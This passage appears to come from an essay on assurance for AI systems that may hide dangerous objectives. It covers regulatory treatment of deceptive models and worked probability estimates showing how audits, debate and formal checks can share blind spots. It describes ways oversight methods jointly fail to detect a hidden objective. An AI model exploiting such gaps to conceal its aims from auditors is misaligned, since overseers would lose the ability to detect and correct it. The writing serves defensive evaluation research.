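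The EU code comes closest to addressing objectives. Its list of possible sources of risk includes model propensities such as misalignment with human intent and harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals. California's act requires developers to report certain incidents in which a model deceives them to escape their controls. Neither requires proof of what a model's objective is, and a developer can address both largely with evidence about behaviour. OpenAI also cites ISO 42001, but that standard covers how an organisation manages AI, so a company can comply without certifying anything about a particular model's objective.

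### Combining the three agendas

The three agendas could each support a different part of one argument. For an AI system that runs a power grid, a proof could show that the gatekeeper blocks every command that breaks the specification. The gatekeeper does not check the advice the system gives operators, but debate training could limit how often that advice is bad. Interpretability could provide evidence that the remaining bad advice does not serve a hidden aim. The argument holds only if all three claims are true. If each has at most a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 15 per cent, whether or not the claims are independent.

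The calculation is different when several methods check the same claim. Suppose a system has a dangerous objective, and an audit of its internals, a debate about its plans and a formal check of its behaviour would each miss the danger 10 per cent of the time. If the misses are independent, all three occur together only once in a thousand cases:

> 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

But the three methods could share a blind spot. If nobody has imagined a certain kind of harm, it will be missing from the specification, the auditor's questions and the judge's instructions. Suppose 5 per cent of dangerous objectives escape all three methods for this reason. Each method still misses 10 per cent overall if it misses about 5.3 per cent of the others independently. The chance that all three miss is then

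> 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05

This is 50 times the first estimate, although no individual method has become less accurate. A developer who began with a 10 per cent suspicion of a dangerous objective, and then saw clean results from three methods that never raise false alarms, should still put the probability at about 0.55 per cent rather than 0.011 per cent. Adding a fourth method with the same blind spot would barely reduce this risk, but halving the blind spot would nearly halve it.

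Researchers could measure the overlap by applying all the methods to the same models with planted objectives and counting the objectives that every method misses. The 3/n rule also limits what this test can show. If the methods jointly missed no objective in a set of 56 models, the size of AuditBench, the true rate of joint misses could still be as high as about 5 per cent. AuditBench has only 14 distinct behaviours, and if models with the same behaviour always pass or fail together, the limit rises to about 19 per cent. To support the figure of one in a thousand, researchers would need about 3,000 models with independently chosen objectives, and at least one method would have to catch each objective.
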